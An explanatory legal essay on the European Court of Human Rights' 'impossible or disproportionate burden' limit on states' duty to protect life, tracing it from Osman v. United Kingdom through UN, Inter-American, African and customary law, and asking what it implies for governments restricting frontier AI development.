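# The "impossible or disproportionate burden" limit on states' duties to protect life, and what it means for restricting frontier AI

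## What the limit says and where it comes from

The "impossible or disproportionate burden" limit (the "burden limit") is a rule of European human rights law that restricts how much a state must do to protect life. States that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty, must refrain from killing and must also take steps against threats to life from criminals, industry and natural hazards. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has broken the treaty, has said that judges must not read this second duty so widely that it puts an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The limit comes from one paragraph of the court's judgment in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned a London schoolteacher who shot a former pupil and killed the boy's father.

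### Article 2 and the duty to act

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights begins with the sentence "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The rest of the article forbids intentional killing, with a short list of exceptions, such as force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. The prohibition requires states to refrain from killing, but the European Court of Human Rights has also drawn positive obligations from the opening sentence, meaning duties to act to protect a right. Article 2 is among the most fundamental provisions of the treaty, and no state may suspend it in peacetime, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of the case law by its Registry that does not bind the judges.

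The Registry divides the positive obligation to protect life into two duties. Under the framework duty, a state must have and enforce laws, licensing and supervision that protect life in general: a criminal code with a police force behind it, safety rules for hospitals, permits and inspections for dangerous plants. The operational duty is narrower. It arises once the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life, and it calls for specific protective steps, such as an arrest or an armed guard. (There is also a procedural duty to investigate deaths afterwards.)

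The requirement that a risk be "real and immediate" applies to the operational duty. Stoyanova (2023) points out in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* that the Court does not impose this requirement when it asks whether a state should have had better regulation in place. A serious danger with no specific date or named victim therefore fits more easily under the framework duty.

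### The Osman case

In 1986 the headmaster of Homerton House School noticed that one of his teachers, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman, then about fourteen. By the following March Paget-Lewis had given Ahmet money, photographed him, and followed his friend Leslie Green home. The headmaster met a police constable four times that month. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and someone stole their files from the office. In April Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman. A psychiatrist for the local education authority saw him three times, judged that he was not mentally ill, and advised that he leave the school. The authority suspended and reprimanded him, and in August let him teach elsewhere.

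Meanwhile, between May and November 1987, someone threw a brick through a window of the family's home, damaged their car's tyres and later its windscreen, and jammed the front door with superglue. A detective sergeant wrote in December that nobody doubted Paget-Lewis was responsible, but that there was no evidence against him. That month Paget-Lewis drove into a van in which Leslie Green was a passenger and, according to the driver, said that in a few months he would be "doing life". A week later he told education officials that he blamed the deputy headmaster, Mr Perkins, for the loss of his job, and alluded to Hungerford, where a gunman had killed sixteen people that year.

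Police officers went to arrest him on 17 December on suspicion of criminal damage, but he was out teaching at another school, and he then disappeared. In January the police listed him as wanted on their national computer but took no other active step to find him. On 7 March 1988 he shot Ali Osman dead and seriously wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the home of the deputy headmaster, Mr Perkins, whom he wounded and whose son he killed. He asked the arresting officers why they had not stopped him, saying he had given them all the warning signs.

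Ahmet and his mother sued the Metropolitan Police for negligence. The Court of Appeal struck out the claim in 1992, holding that public policy protected the police from negligence suits over how they investigate and suppress crime. No English court heard evidence on what the police had known, and the family took the case to Strasbourg.

### The two paragraphs

The British government did not deny that Article 2 could oblige the police to protect one private person from another, but it argued for a very narrow duty. It said the duty arose only where the authorities knew of a real, direct and immediate threat and had assumed responsibility for the person's safety. Even then, the state would breach the duty only through gross dereliction or wilful disregard, and only if the step it failed to take would probably have prevented the attack.

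The Court said in paragraph 115 of the judgment that a state's primary duty is to have effective criminal law and the machinery to enforce it. This is the framework duty as it applies to violent crime. The Court said that "in certain well-defined circumstances" the authorities may also have to take preventive operational measures to protect an individual from another person who threatens their life.

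In paragraph 116, the judges held that the duty must "be interpreted in a way which does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden". They gave three reasons: policing modern societies is difficult, human conduct is unpredictable, and the authorities have to make operational choices about priorities and resources. They concluded that not every claimed risk to life obliges the authorities to act. They added that the police must respect due process and the suspect's rights, including liberty under Article 5 of the Convention and private life under Article 8.

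Only the last of the Court's three reasons concerns scarce resources; unpredictability concerns what anyone could have known. The Court also framed the limit as an instruction for interpreting the duty, so the duty never included measures that would be a disproportionate burden. A government therefore does not have to raise the limit as a defence based on cost after the judges have found a breach.

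The Court stated what lawyers now call the *Osman* test. The applicant must show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of one or more identified people from someone else's crimes, and that the authorities failed to take measures within their powers which, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid that risk. "Might have been expected to" is easier to satisfy than the government's "would have been likely to". The judges also rejected the requirement of gross negligence or wilful disregard as too rigid for a right of this importance. It is enough that the authorities "did not do all that could be reasonably expected of them". The paragraph that protects states from excessive demands therefore also sets a fairly demanding standard of care, and both sides in later cases quote from it.

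### Why the family lost

The Court found no violation of Article 2, by seventeen votes to three. It found no decisive stage at which the police knew, or should have known, that the Osmans' lives were at real and immediate risk. In the spring of 1987 nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger, and nothing tied the teacher to the graffiti or the stolen files. A psychiatrist had seen no sign of illness or of a propensity to violence in the teacher, so police officers could not be expected to see one. None of the vandalism was life-threatening, and the judges thought the threats of December 1987 were vague or aimed at someone other than the Osmans.

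The Court then considered what the police might have done: search his home, have him detained under mental health law, or look harder for him after he disappeared. It found that the family had not shown that any of these steps, judged reasonably, would have removed the danger, or that an English court would have convicted or detained him on the evidence available. It also could not blame the police for giving weight to the presumption of innocence when they reasonably believed they lacked the grounds to arrest or search.

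The judges decided *Osman* on what the police knew, whether the proposed steps would have worked, and the suspect's rights. They did not ask how many officers or how much money a guard on the house would have required, or whether that would have been too much. *Osman* is therefore the authority for the burden limit but a poor guide to how heavy a burden must be to count as disproportionate.

The three dissenters applied the same law as the majority. Judge De Meyer, joined by two colleagues, thought that from December 1987 the authorities could hardly have doubted that worse was coming, and that they should have taken Paget-Lewis into custody. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, had split ten to seven in the government's favour. A test based on what officials "ought to have known" depends a good deal on how each judge reads the evidence.

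The family won on another point. The Court held unanimously that striking out their negligence claim had breached their right of access to a court under Article 6, because the English judges had treated the police immunity as a complete defence without weighing anything against it. Although the police had not breached their duty to protect life, the family was entitled to have them account for their conduct in court. The Court awarded the two applicants £10,000 each.

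### When the duty arises and what it demands

The burden limit narrows both the situations in which a duty to protect life arises and what the authorities must do once it has arisen. The remark that not every claimed risk counts refers to the first of these effects. The European Court of Human Rights combined the two in *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), where it said that the limit governs the "scope and content" of positive obligations.

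That case shows how the limit applies to the content of the duty. A Bulgarian anti-terrorist officer, Mr Sharkov, died in an operation to arrest a heavily armed man who had barricaded his flat. The authorities clearly knew of the danger, since that was why they had sent the specialist squad. The judges accepted that the commanders seemed to have rushed the operation and underestimated the gunman. They still found that the state had taken reasonable steps to protect the officer, because it had gathered intelligence, discussed the options and sent trained men under an unbroken chain of command. Bulgaria did lose on its failure to investigate the death properly. The Court explained that reasonableness is a looser standard than the strict necessity it applies when state agents themselves use lethal force. It also declined to review the squad's equipment, because it considered national authorities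 better placed to divide limited resources between worthy needs.

The limit also applies at the other point, where the duty arises, because it affects what a state "ought to have known". Finding out about dangers takes staff, studies and money, so, as Stoyanova observes, what a state should have known depends partly on what it is reasonable to ask of it. A government can therefore rely on the burden limit twice in one case, first to argue that it had no duty to look for the risk and then to argue that the remedy was too burdensome.

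Critics think the result favours governments too much. Briggs (2022), in *Discovering the ‘Restrictive Triage’ which Undermines the Operational Duty under Article 2*, finds a persistent inconsistency in the Strasbourg and British case law, where judges praise the right to life as a basic value of democratic societies but then take a highly restrictive approach to the operational duty. The outcome in *Osman* fits that description. The wording of the test is less one-sided, and applicants have won under it, including in several domestic violence cases where the Court found that the authorities should have foreseen a killing.

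### Means, hindsight and the choice of measures

Three further rules determine how the limit works in practice. The Grand Chamber, the largest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, restated two of them in *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021). In May 2012 a woman told the Austrian police that her husband had raped and choked her, and had threatened every day for weeks to kill her and their children. The police barred him from the family home and took his keys. The prosecutor opened criminal proceedings but did not detain him. Three days after her report, he went to the children's school, asked a teacher if he could speak to his son alone, and shot the boy in the basement.

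The Court said the operational duty is an obligation of means, which is a duty to make reasonable efforts. If officials identify a real and immediate risk and respond with appropriate measures, the state does not violate the duty merely because those measures fail. Reasonable efforts include assessing how serious the danger is. The Court reviews the quality of that assessment as well as the measures that followed, so officials who have warning signs cannot rely on having made no inquiry.

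Under the rule against hindsight, judges must assess a case by what the authorities knew, or ought to have known, at the time, and must be cautious about revisiting events with later knowledge. This rule was decisive in *Kurt*. The majority accepted that telling the school would, in retrospect, have been desirable, but held that on the information then available nobody could have foreseen that the father would get hold of a gun and kill his son in a classroom building. *Kurt v Austria*, a commentary from the Oxford Human Rights Hub, says there is little doubt today that a better risk assessment and a warning to the school would have prevented the murder. That can be true without contradicting the majority, because Austria's responsibility depended only on what could have been foreseen at the time. Seven of the seventeen judges dissented.

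In *Kurt*, the Court also used the burden limit to keep the duty from growing too far when it loosened one part of the test. It accepted that "immediate" needs a more flexible reading in domestic violence cases, where attacks tend to escalate and officials may foresee the next one without knowing when or where it will happen. Directly after saying so, it repeated that the authorities must not bear an impossible or disproportionate burden.

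The remaining rule is the margin of appreciation, the room for choice that the Court leaves to national authorities. A state that must protect life may in principle choose how, and even if it neglects a measure that its own law provides for, it can still meet its duty in another way. The Registry's guide on Article 2 links the margin closely to the burden limit and describes it as wide in "difficult social and technical spheres". Stoyanova (2018) explains the reasoning in *The Disjunctive Structure of Positive Rights under the European Convention*. A state can comply with a ban on torture only by not torturing, whereas any of a wide range of measures might be enough to meet a duty to protect. An applicant who proves that the government did not adopt one particular measure has therefore not yet proved a breach.

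A state's choice of measures must meet a minimum standard. In *Kurt* the Court described the measures open to officials as a toolbox, and said it must be satisfied that the law gives them enough tools to match the level of risk. This connects the framework duty to the operational duty, because police officers can use only the powers that a legislature has given them. A state may be held responsible if its law gave officials no adequate power to act. How far the limit reduces these duties also depends on the kind of danger. The Court has said more about dangerous activities, such as running a chemical plant or a waste site, than about lone gunmen.

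### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. People who fear that such systems could cause deaths on a large scale have proposed restrictions that vary widely in burden. A rule that developers must report large training runs would cost a government little more than an office to read the reports. Licensing would cost more, and a moratorium lasting years could deprive a whole population of medical, scientific and economic gains. If a state's duty to protect life does cover the dangers of frontier AI, the question is whether these restrictions are too burdensome for that duty to require. No court appears to have applied the burden limit to any such measure, so the answer has to come by analogy from cases about gunmen, violent husbands and industrial accidents.

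## Which states are bound, and how the limit is worded outside Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, which are not members, so *Osman* places no duty on either government. Anyone who argues that they must restrict frontier AI has to find another source for the duty to protect life and check whether it carries the same limit.

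The nearest equivalent is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the "Covenant"), a 1966 United Nations treaty. Article 6 gives every human being a right to life and requires the law to protect it. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, monitors how states carry out the treaty and publishes "general comments" on what its articles mean. These comments do not bind states, though courts and governments often treat them as the leading interpretation.

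### General Comment 36

The burden limit appears in paragraph 21 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) on the right to life. States have a due diligence obligation, meaning a duty of reasonable care, to take "reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them". The measures must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats to life" from private persons and entities whose conduct is not attributable to the state. A company training an AI model fits that description.

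Paragraph 21 differs from *Osman* mainly in requiring only a reasonably foreseeable threat, rather than a real and immediate risk to identified people. The threat need not be imminent or have identifiable victims. This helps a claimant worried about frontier AI, since nobody can say when a catastrophe would happen or whom it would kill first. The advantage over European law is smaller than this comparison suggests, because paragraph 21 combines two duties that the European judges separate, and one of them, the framework duty, also applies without an immediate risk. The Committee has also not defined "reasonably foreseeable".

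The Committee left out the word "impossible", which probably changes nothing, because a measure that no state could carry out would not be reasonable. Its endnotes cite paragraph 116 of *Osman* for the general duty of due diligence, but for the wording on disproportionate burdens they cite an Inter-American judgment on an indigenous community in Paraguay. That case was about public policy and had little to do with policing.

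Other paragraphs are also relevant to AI. Under paragraph 7, a state can violate Article 6 even if the threat never kills anyone, so a claimant would not have to wait for a disaster before bringing a case. Paragraph 22 requires states to regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. Under paragraph 67, a public emergency can affect how much a state must do to protect life.

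The Committee's language is stricter in two places. A state may not plead lack of money to reduce its duty to care for prisoners, because it has taken control of their lives. States must also take "all necessary measures" to stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups, and that passage does not mention burdens. If a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a lawyer might argue that the weapons passage applies to the model. But the Committee was writing about weapons, and a general-purpose model is at most a means of obtaining one.

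### The United States

The United States has been a party to the Covenant since 1992. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1992) recommended ratification with several reservations and declarations. One declaration made Articles 1 to 27 "not self-executing", so a person cannot enforce them in an American court unless Congress has passed a law giving them effect. The reservation to Article 6 preserves the death penalty but does not affect the duty to protect people from private threats.

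The United States and the Human Rights Committee disagree about who decides whether a reservation is valid, a dispute that affects executions far more than AI. The Committee considers reservations to the core obligations of Article 6 incompatible with the treaty. The US government's *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, submitted in 1995, accepted that overbroad reservations were a proper concern but disputed the Committee's claim to decide which ones were valid.

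A second disagreement is about territory. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), the Human Rights Committee regretted that the government still denied that the Covenant protects people who are under American jurisdiction but outside American territory. On the government's view, if a model trained in California might kill people both there and in Jakarta, the treaty protects only the people in California. Because an AI catastrophe that threatens the whole world also threatens people in the United States, the territorial dispute matters less for such risks than it does for drone strikes or offshore detention. In 2017, commenting on a draft of General Comment 36, the government also contested the Committee's account of states' duties regarding private actors, an objection that would matter more for AI.

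Enforcement is weak. The Committee can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have joined the Covenant's first Optional Protocol. The *United States of America Ratification History*, a chart of treaty dates, gives no date for that protocol, and in 2023 the Committee was still asking the government to consider joining. The chart shows that the United States accepted Article 41 in June 1992. That article allows other states that have accepted the same procedure to complain to the Committee, but the process ends in conciliation and a report, without a binding judgment. No state used the procedure in its first four decades.

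The United States has also withdrawn from much of the UN's human rights system. It left the Human Rights Council in 2025 and then refused to attend the Council's regular review of the US human rights record. ABC News, in *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review* (2026), quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying "we give no credibility to the agency". According to Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026), the US absence on 10 November 2026 was the second and was unprecedented in the review's history.

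None of this releases the United States from the Covenant. The Council is a political body of governments, separate from the Committee of experts that monitors the treaty. A presidential memorandum of January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 66 bodies that the country is to leave. Neither the Covenant nor its Committee is listed, although the review of other memberships continues, according to the memorandum. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause.

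### China

China signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights* records, but has not ratified it. In December 2025, the Wikipedia article *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* listed 175 parties and six states, including China, that had only signed. The advocacy group Human Rights in China explains that a signatory is not yet bound by the treaty's specific provisions but must not defeat its purpose. It would be hard to derive a duty to license AI laboratories from that obligation. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, where it was in force before China resumed control.

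China is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 6 of that treaty recognises every child's right to life and requires states to ensure children's survival and development "to the maximum extent possible". A danger to everyone would also threaten children, so the Convention gives a claimant a treaty argument against China that the Covenant does not. China has not accepted the procedure that would let individuals complain about a breach.

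### The Inter-American and African versions

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, adopted the burden limit in *Pueblo Bello Massacre v. Colombia* (2006). In January 1990, paramilitaries had seized 43 villagers and killed them or made them disappear. The Court said that a state is not responsible for every abuse one private person commits against another. Its duty depends on whether it knew of a real and imminent danger to a specific person or group and had a reasonable chance of preventing it. The Court quoted the European case law on impossible or disproportionate burdens in support.

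Colombia still lost because its laws had encouraged civilians to form armed groups, and it had then failed to dismantle them or to protect people in an area it knew was dangerous. A state that helped create a danger therefore has a weaker claim that controlling it would be too great a burden. By analogy, a government that subsidises frontier AI training might owe more protection than one that only tolerates it, though no court has said so.

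Two months later the Court applied the limit to social policy. In *Sawhoyamaxa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2006), families had been living beside a highway without clean water, enough food or regular medical care while officials delayed their claim to ancestral land. A number of them had died, many of them children. The Inter-American judges replaced *Osman*'s reference to the difficulties of policing with the difficulty of planning and adopting public policies, and kept its point about priorities and resources. They found a violation because the president had acknowledged the emergency by decree in 1999 and the aid that followed was inadequate. The UN Human Rights Committee cites this judgment for its own burden limit, so its version comes from a case about what a government should have planned and paid for, which is closer to regulating an industry than a police manhunt is.

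*González et al. ("Cotton Field") v. Mexico* (2009) shows that a state's responsibility can depend on whether it knew of a danger to particular people. Three young women disappeared in Ciudad Juárez in 2001, during a long series of murders of women there, and their bodies were found in a cotton field. Before they disappeared, the authorities knew that women in the city were in danger, and the Court found that they had failed by having no general prevention policy. It did not hold Mexico responsible for the killings on that ground alone, because nobody had shown that officials knew of a real and immediate danger to these three women. Once the families had reported them missing, the danger was specific, and the police did not carry out the prompt and serious search they owed. A claim based on this reasoning against a state that had ignored warnings about AI would resemble the situation before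 the disappearances, with a known general danger and no identifiable victim.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights interprets the African Charter, to which nearly every African Union member is a party. Its General Comment 3 (2015) says that a state can be responsible for killings by non-state actors if it fails to exercise due diligence to prevent them, and it extends the duty to threats from corporations. Like *Osman*, it refers to real and immediate risks to life. It limits the duty through the concept of due diligence, while the other two systems use the concept of burdens.

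Neither regional treaty binds the United States or China. The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it. The Inter-American Commission can examine complaints against the United States under an older declaration of rights, but the US government does not regard the Commission's recommendations as binding.

### Due diligence in general international law

Customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law, applies to both countries without ratification. One rule is that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied this rule in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in Albanian waters. The standard is again due diligence. But the duty is owed to other states, so it does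 not protect a government's own population.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this duty in its 2001 draft articles on the prevention of transboundary harm. A state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders from hazardous activities, or at least to reduce the risk. Risk here includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from frontier AI. According to the commentary, care must be proportional to the danger, and ultrahazardous activities call for much stricter policies and enforcement. A poor state may do less than a rich one, but every state must do some minimum monitoring of hazardous activities.

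Article 10 lists factors for states to consider when they negotiate over preventive measures. These include the degree of risk, the activity's social and economic benefits, who is willing to pay, the activity's economic viability in relation to the costs of prevention, and whether it could be carried out elsewhere or by other means. *Osman* refers only to burdens on the authorities, whereas Article 10 explicitly includes the costs to an industry and the benefits it brings. The factors are meant to help states reach a fair balance between their interests, and do not set an upper limit on the duty to prevent harm.

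These articles have two weaknesses as a basis for restricting AI. They are not a treaty, although courts draw on them as evidence of customary law, and the commission that wrote them is one of the 66 bodies on the US withdrawal list. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". If a terrorist used a model to help engineer a pathogen that spread abroad, the harm would be physical, but it is unclear whether it would count as a consequence of training the model.

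Two advisory opinions of 2025 raised the standard of diligence for one global danger, climate change. In July the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and it called this standard stringent because the threat is grave. The seriousness of a risk depends on its probability and magnitude. What a state must do also depends on its capabilities, so richer countries owe more. The court added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

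The Inter-American Court reached a similar result under human rights law in its advisory opinion OC-32/25, published the same month. It required "enhanced" due diligence because the harm from climate change could be extreme and irreversible. States must assess the risks in depth, act on the best available science, supervise companies and keep their measures under review. Targets for cutting emissions should reflect each state's capacity and its contribution to climate change.

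Applying the climate opinions to AI requires an argument by analogy, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a version of it. The paper argues that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when harm may be irreversible, is a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life, the argument goes, it obliges states to regulate AI's potential to cause human extinction. If the paper is right about the principle's status, China's failure to ratify the Covenant would matter much less. But the paper acknowledges that lawyers dispute the principle's exact scope and that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses an existential threat. Both climate courts, by contrast, could rely on decades of agreed science about the cause of the harm. Their opinions are therefore good authority that the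 diligence required of states rises with the stakes, but weaker authority on how much a state must do when experts disagree about the danger itself.

A state that wanted to bring such a claim would also have trouble finding a court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both sides consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general compulsory jurisdiction.

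| Instrument | Wording of the limit or standard | States bound | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention, Article 2 (*Osman*) | No "impossible or disproportionate burden"; real and immediate risk for the operational duty | 46 European states; not the US or China | Individuals and other member states, before the European Court of Human Rights; judgments bind |
| Covenant, Article 6 (General Comment 36) | Reasonable measures without "disproportionate burdens"; reasonably foreseeable threats | 175 parties, including the US; China has only signed | Individuals, if the state has joined the Optional Protocol (the US has not); other states under Article 41; findings do not bind |
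| American Convention, Article 4 (*Pueblo Bello*, *Sawhoyamaxa*, OC-32/25) | No impossible or disproportionate burden; enhanced diligence for climate harm | Most Latin American and some Caribbean states; not the US | Individuals petition the Inter-American Commission, which can refer cases to the Court; judgments bind states that accept its jurisdiction |
| African Charter, Article 4 (General Comment 3) | Due diligence; real and immediate risks | Nearly all African Union members | Individuals, groups and states, before the African Commission; the African Court for states that accept it |
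| Customary duty to prevent cross-border harm (2001 draft articles, 2025 climate opinion) | "All appropriate measures"; care rises with the risk and the state's means | All states, including the US and China | Injured states, before the International Court of Justice if both sides consent |

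## How strict the limit is for different kinds of danger

Once it is clear which treaty binds a state, the next step is to classify the danger. The European Court of Human Rights uses similar wording about impossible or disproportionate burdens in cases about murderers, rubbish tips and mudslides, but the limit protects governments more in some kinds of case than in others. It protects a government most when someone asks it to spend public money on a benefit. The protection is still substantial when the government failed to stop a stranger's crime, weaker when it authorised the activity that put people in danger, and almost absent in prisons. The Inter-American and UN versions of the limit draw on the European one, so these cases are a reasonable guide to all three systems.

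### Crime

The limit is strong in cases about crime because two of the considerations in *Osman*, unpredictable human conduct and the rights of suspects, apply particularly to crime. The danger from methane at a rubbish tip involves no suspects, and engineers can usually predict how the gas will behave.

The Court does not always require an identified victim. The Registry's guide on Article 2 lists cases in which the Court expected states to protect society in general from a dangerous person or group, even though nobody could have named the victims in advance. These dangerous people included convicts on prison leave and the terrorists who took hostages in *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017).

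The Court is also more demanding about guns. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), Finland lost because the police had not taken a gun away from a student before he carried out a school shooting. His internet posts contained no specific threat but cast doubt on whether he could safely own a gun. The Court reasoned that firearms carry a high inherent risk to life, so a state must have safeguards against their misuse and apply them rigorously. The state controlled who could have the gun, even though the student was as unpredictable as any other criminal.

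### Dangerous activities

The leading case on man-made hazards is the Grand Chamber's judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). From 1972 four districts of Istanbul dumped household waste on an empty hillside at Ümraniye. People later built houses there without permission, and by 1991 some stood fifty metres from the refuse. That year the local district council asked a court to appoint experts to inspect the site. Their report of 7 May warned that decomposing waste gives off methane, which can explode when mixed with air, and that the tip had no equipment to prevent this. The experts wrote "May God preserve us" because the houses were so close.

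The authorities then argued with one another. Three councils applied to have the report set aside but did not pursue the matter. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the city to bring the tip up to standard, and the city council resisted. In August 1992 the district's mayor asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed him, arguing in part that his district had done nothing to clean up the site either. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. The refuse slid onto about ten houses, and thirty-nine people died.

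Turkey relied heavily on the burden limit. Its lawyers said that critics were in effect asking the authorities to remove thousands of people from their homes and to move, overnight, a waste site that had operated for more than twenty years. They argued that such projects need long planning and large investments, and that the Court had no right to choose a policy for Istanbul's slums.

The judges agreed that they should not impose their own view of the best policy, and that Turkey could rely on both the burden limit and a wide margin of appreciation. Turkey lost because the judges found that a much smaller measure, a gas-extraction system installed in time, could have worked "without diverting the State's resources to an excessive degree". Turkish regulations already required such a system, and the authorities had the power to install it.

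The Court measured the burden by a modest precaution that might have worked, not by the huge one the government wanted to discuss. A state therefore gains little by proving that it could not afford the most expensive remedy. The Court gave no figure for the cost of the system and did not say how much diversion would have been excessive.

The nature of the activity also counted against Turkey. For dangerous activities, the framework duty requires regulations on licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision that match the level of risk to human life. The public has a right to information about the danger. The Court stressed that the authorities "themselves had set up the site and authorised its operation". After the explosion, a committee of experts put a quarter of the blame on the residents for living there. The Court did not hold their living there against them, because the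 state had tolerated the houses for years, taxed the occupants and sold them public services.

Even in this field, states do not have to eliminate risk. According to the Registry's guide, a state that runs or authorises a dangerous activity must use rules and sufficient control to reduce the risk to a "reasonable minimum". The state has not breached its duty if someone still dies because one person was careless or because of an unlucky chain of events.

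*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) shows how much can depend on the classification. The Pionerskoye reservoir holds drinking water for Vladivostok. When it fills too quickly, the operator has to release water into the river, or the dam might break. In June 1999 the head of the state-owned water company warned the city that rubbish and bushes had clogged the river channel, so a release could flood an area with more than 5,000 inhabitants. The city's emergency commission called for clearing the channel and ordered the company to restore the flood alarm. Workers took thirty old cars out of the river, but in July 2001 officials again found the channel overgrown and littered with car bodies.

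On 7 August 2001 a month's rain fell in a day. The company raised the release from 12 to 167 cubic metres a second. The commission had wanted the channel that received this water to be able to carry at least 30 to 40. One woman waded through breast-deep water with her 21-month-old son. All six applicants survived, but the Court applied Article 2 to the three who had been at home, because their lives had been in danger.

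Russia blamed the rain, which it said nobody could have foreseen. The Court accepted that the rain was exceptional and that the company could not have avoided releasing the water. But it held that a reservoir is a man-made industrial facility, and that running one in a region of heavy rains and typhoons is a dangerous industrial activity. The weather that day therefore did not make the case one of natural disaster. The Court also saw nothing impossible or disproportionate in expecting the authorities to carry out their own decisions. Officials who have concluded in writing that a precaution is necessary will struggle to argue later that it was too much to ask.

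### Natural disasters

The Court compared natural and man-made dangers in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, has mudslides almost every year. In August 1999 one of them badly damaged a dam that had opened that year. The Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitors such hazards, asked for emergency repairs and an early warning system. By January 2000 it thought rebuilding the dam was unfeasible for the time being, and asked at least for observation posts upstream to alert the town. The regional authorities received four warnings and acted on none. The mudslides of July 2000 killed eight people by the official count.

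The Court said that the burden limit deserves "even greater weight in the sphere of emergency relief" after a weather event than in cases about man-made dangerous activities, because the weather is "beyond human control". It did not elaborate, but the practical difference is that a government can only limit the damage from a mudslide, using dams, alarms and evacuations that it has to pay for out of public funds. With a factory, it can also stop the danger at its source by refusing a licence or ordering a shutdown, often at the owner's expense.

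Under the same judgment, the scope of the duty depends on the origin of the threat and on how far the risk is "susceptible to mitigation". The second factor matters for newer risks. It also means that a state may have to do more about a natural danger that is easy to reduce than the danger's origin alone would suggest.

Russia lost even though the standard was more lenient. The government gave no reason for failing to set up the observation posts. The district had received no money for repairs after the 1999 mudslide, but the authorities found funds in 2001, after people had died. When the Court asked what other safety measures Russia had considered, the government could name only the dam and an older mud collector, both of which it had neglected. The judges remarked that the authorities had discretion over which measures to take but had taken none.

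The Court later took a similar approach to earthquakes. According to the Registry's summary of *Erdal Muhammet Arslan and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), the Court said that states cannot control earthquakes but must take measures to reduce the effects of foreseeable ones.

Turkey and Russia lost all three of the disaster cases described here, so the results do not show how much the classification matters. In Istanbul, Vladivostok and Tyrnauz, officials had a written warning and could have taken a fairly modest precaution, but did not. The judges never had to decide what a state must do when the only precaution likely to work is extremely expensive. Supporters of a moratorium on frontier AI tend to see their own case that way.

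### Public budgets and detention

Review is lightest when an applicant asks the state to pay for something. In *Sentges v. the Netherlands* (2003), a teenager with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, who could not stand or lift his arms, wanted his health insurance fund to provide a robotic arm for his wheelchair. With it, he could have poured a drink, turned the pages of a book or scratched himself without help. It would also have saved his carers one to three hours a day. The robotic arm cost about €36,000. A national advisory board recommended that the insurance scheme cover such arms, but the health minister decided against it.

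The European Court of Human Rights declared the complaint inadmissible. It said the margin of appreciation is "even wider" when a case concerns priorities in the use of limited state resources, and it cited the paragraph of *Osman* that contains the burden limit. The advisory board had estimated that 150 to 400 people a year might qualify. At €36,000 each, they would cost about €5 million to €14 million a year before any savings, a modest sum for a national health system, but the judges did not ask whether the Netherlands could afford it. They thought the Dutch authorities knew the competing demands better than an international court could, and they were aware that a ruling for one patient would set a precedent for every member state.

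In *Pentiacova and Others v. Moldova* (2005), the Court rejected a claim by kidney patients who wanted more public funding for their treatment. *Fundamental Rights and Limited Possibilities* (Munaretto, 2024) quotes the Court's reason, which was that the money would have to come from "other worthy needs funded by the taxpayer". In *McDonald v the United Kingdom* (2014), a local authority had replaced a disabled woman's night-time carer with incontinence pads. The Court said that a country's economic well-being may well justify decisions about allocating limited resources. It found a breach only for a period when the authority had not complied with British law.

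*Sentges* and *McDonald* concerned Article 8, the right to private life, which expressly allows governments to weigh the country's economic well-being. Article 2, the right to life, has no such clause, but the Court has been almost as deferential about health spending in Article 2 cases. It has said that it should not take a stand on how states allocate public funds for health care.

The Grand Chamber set out states' duties for hospital care in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), a case about a man who died after nasal surgery. According to the Registry's guide, a state must regulate public and private hospitals and make the rules effective through supervision and enforcement. If it has done so, a doctor's mistake or poor coordination between departments does not breach the duty to protect life. The Court makes exceptions where staff knowingly deny a patient life-saving emergency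 treatment, and where a systemic failure that the authorities knew about, or ought to have known about, deprives a patient of such treatment.

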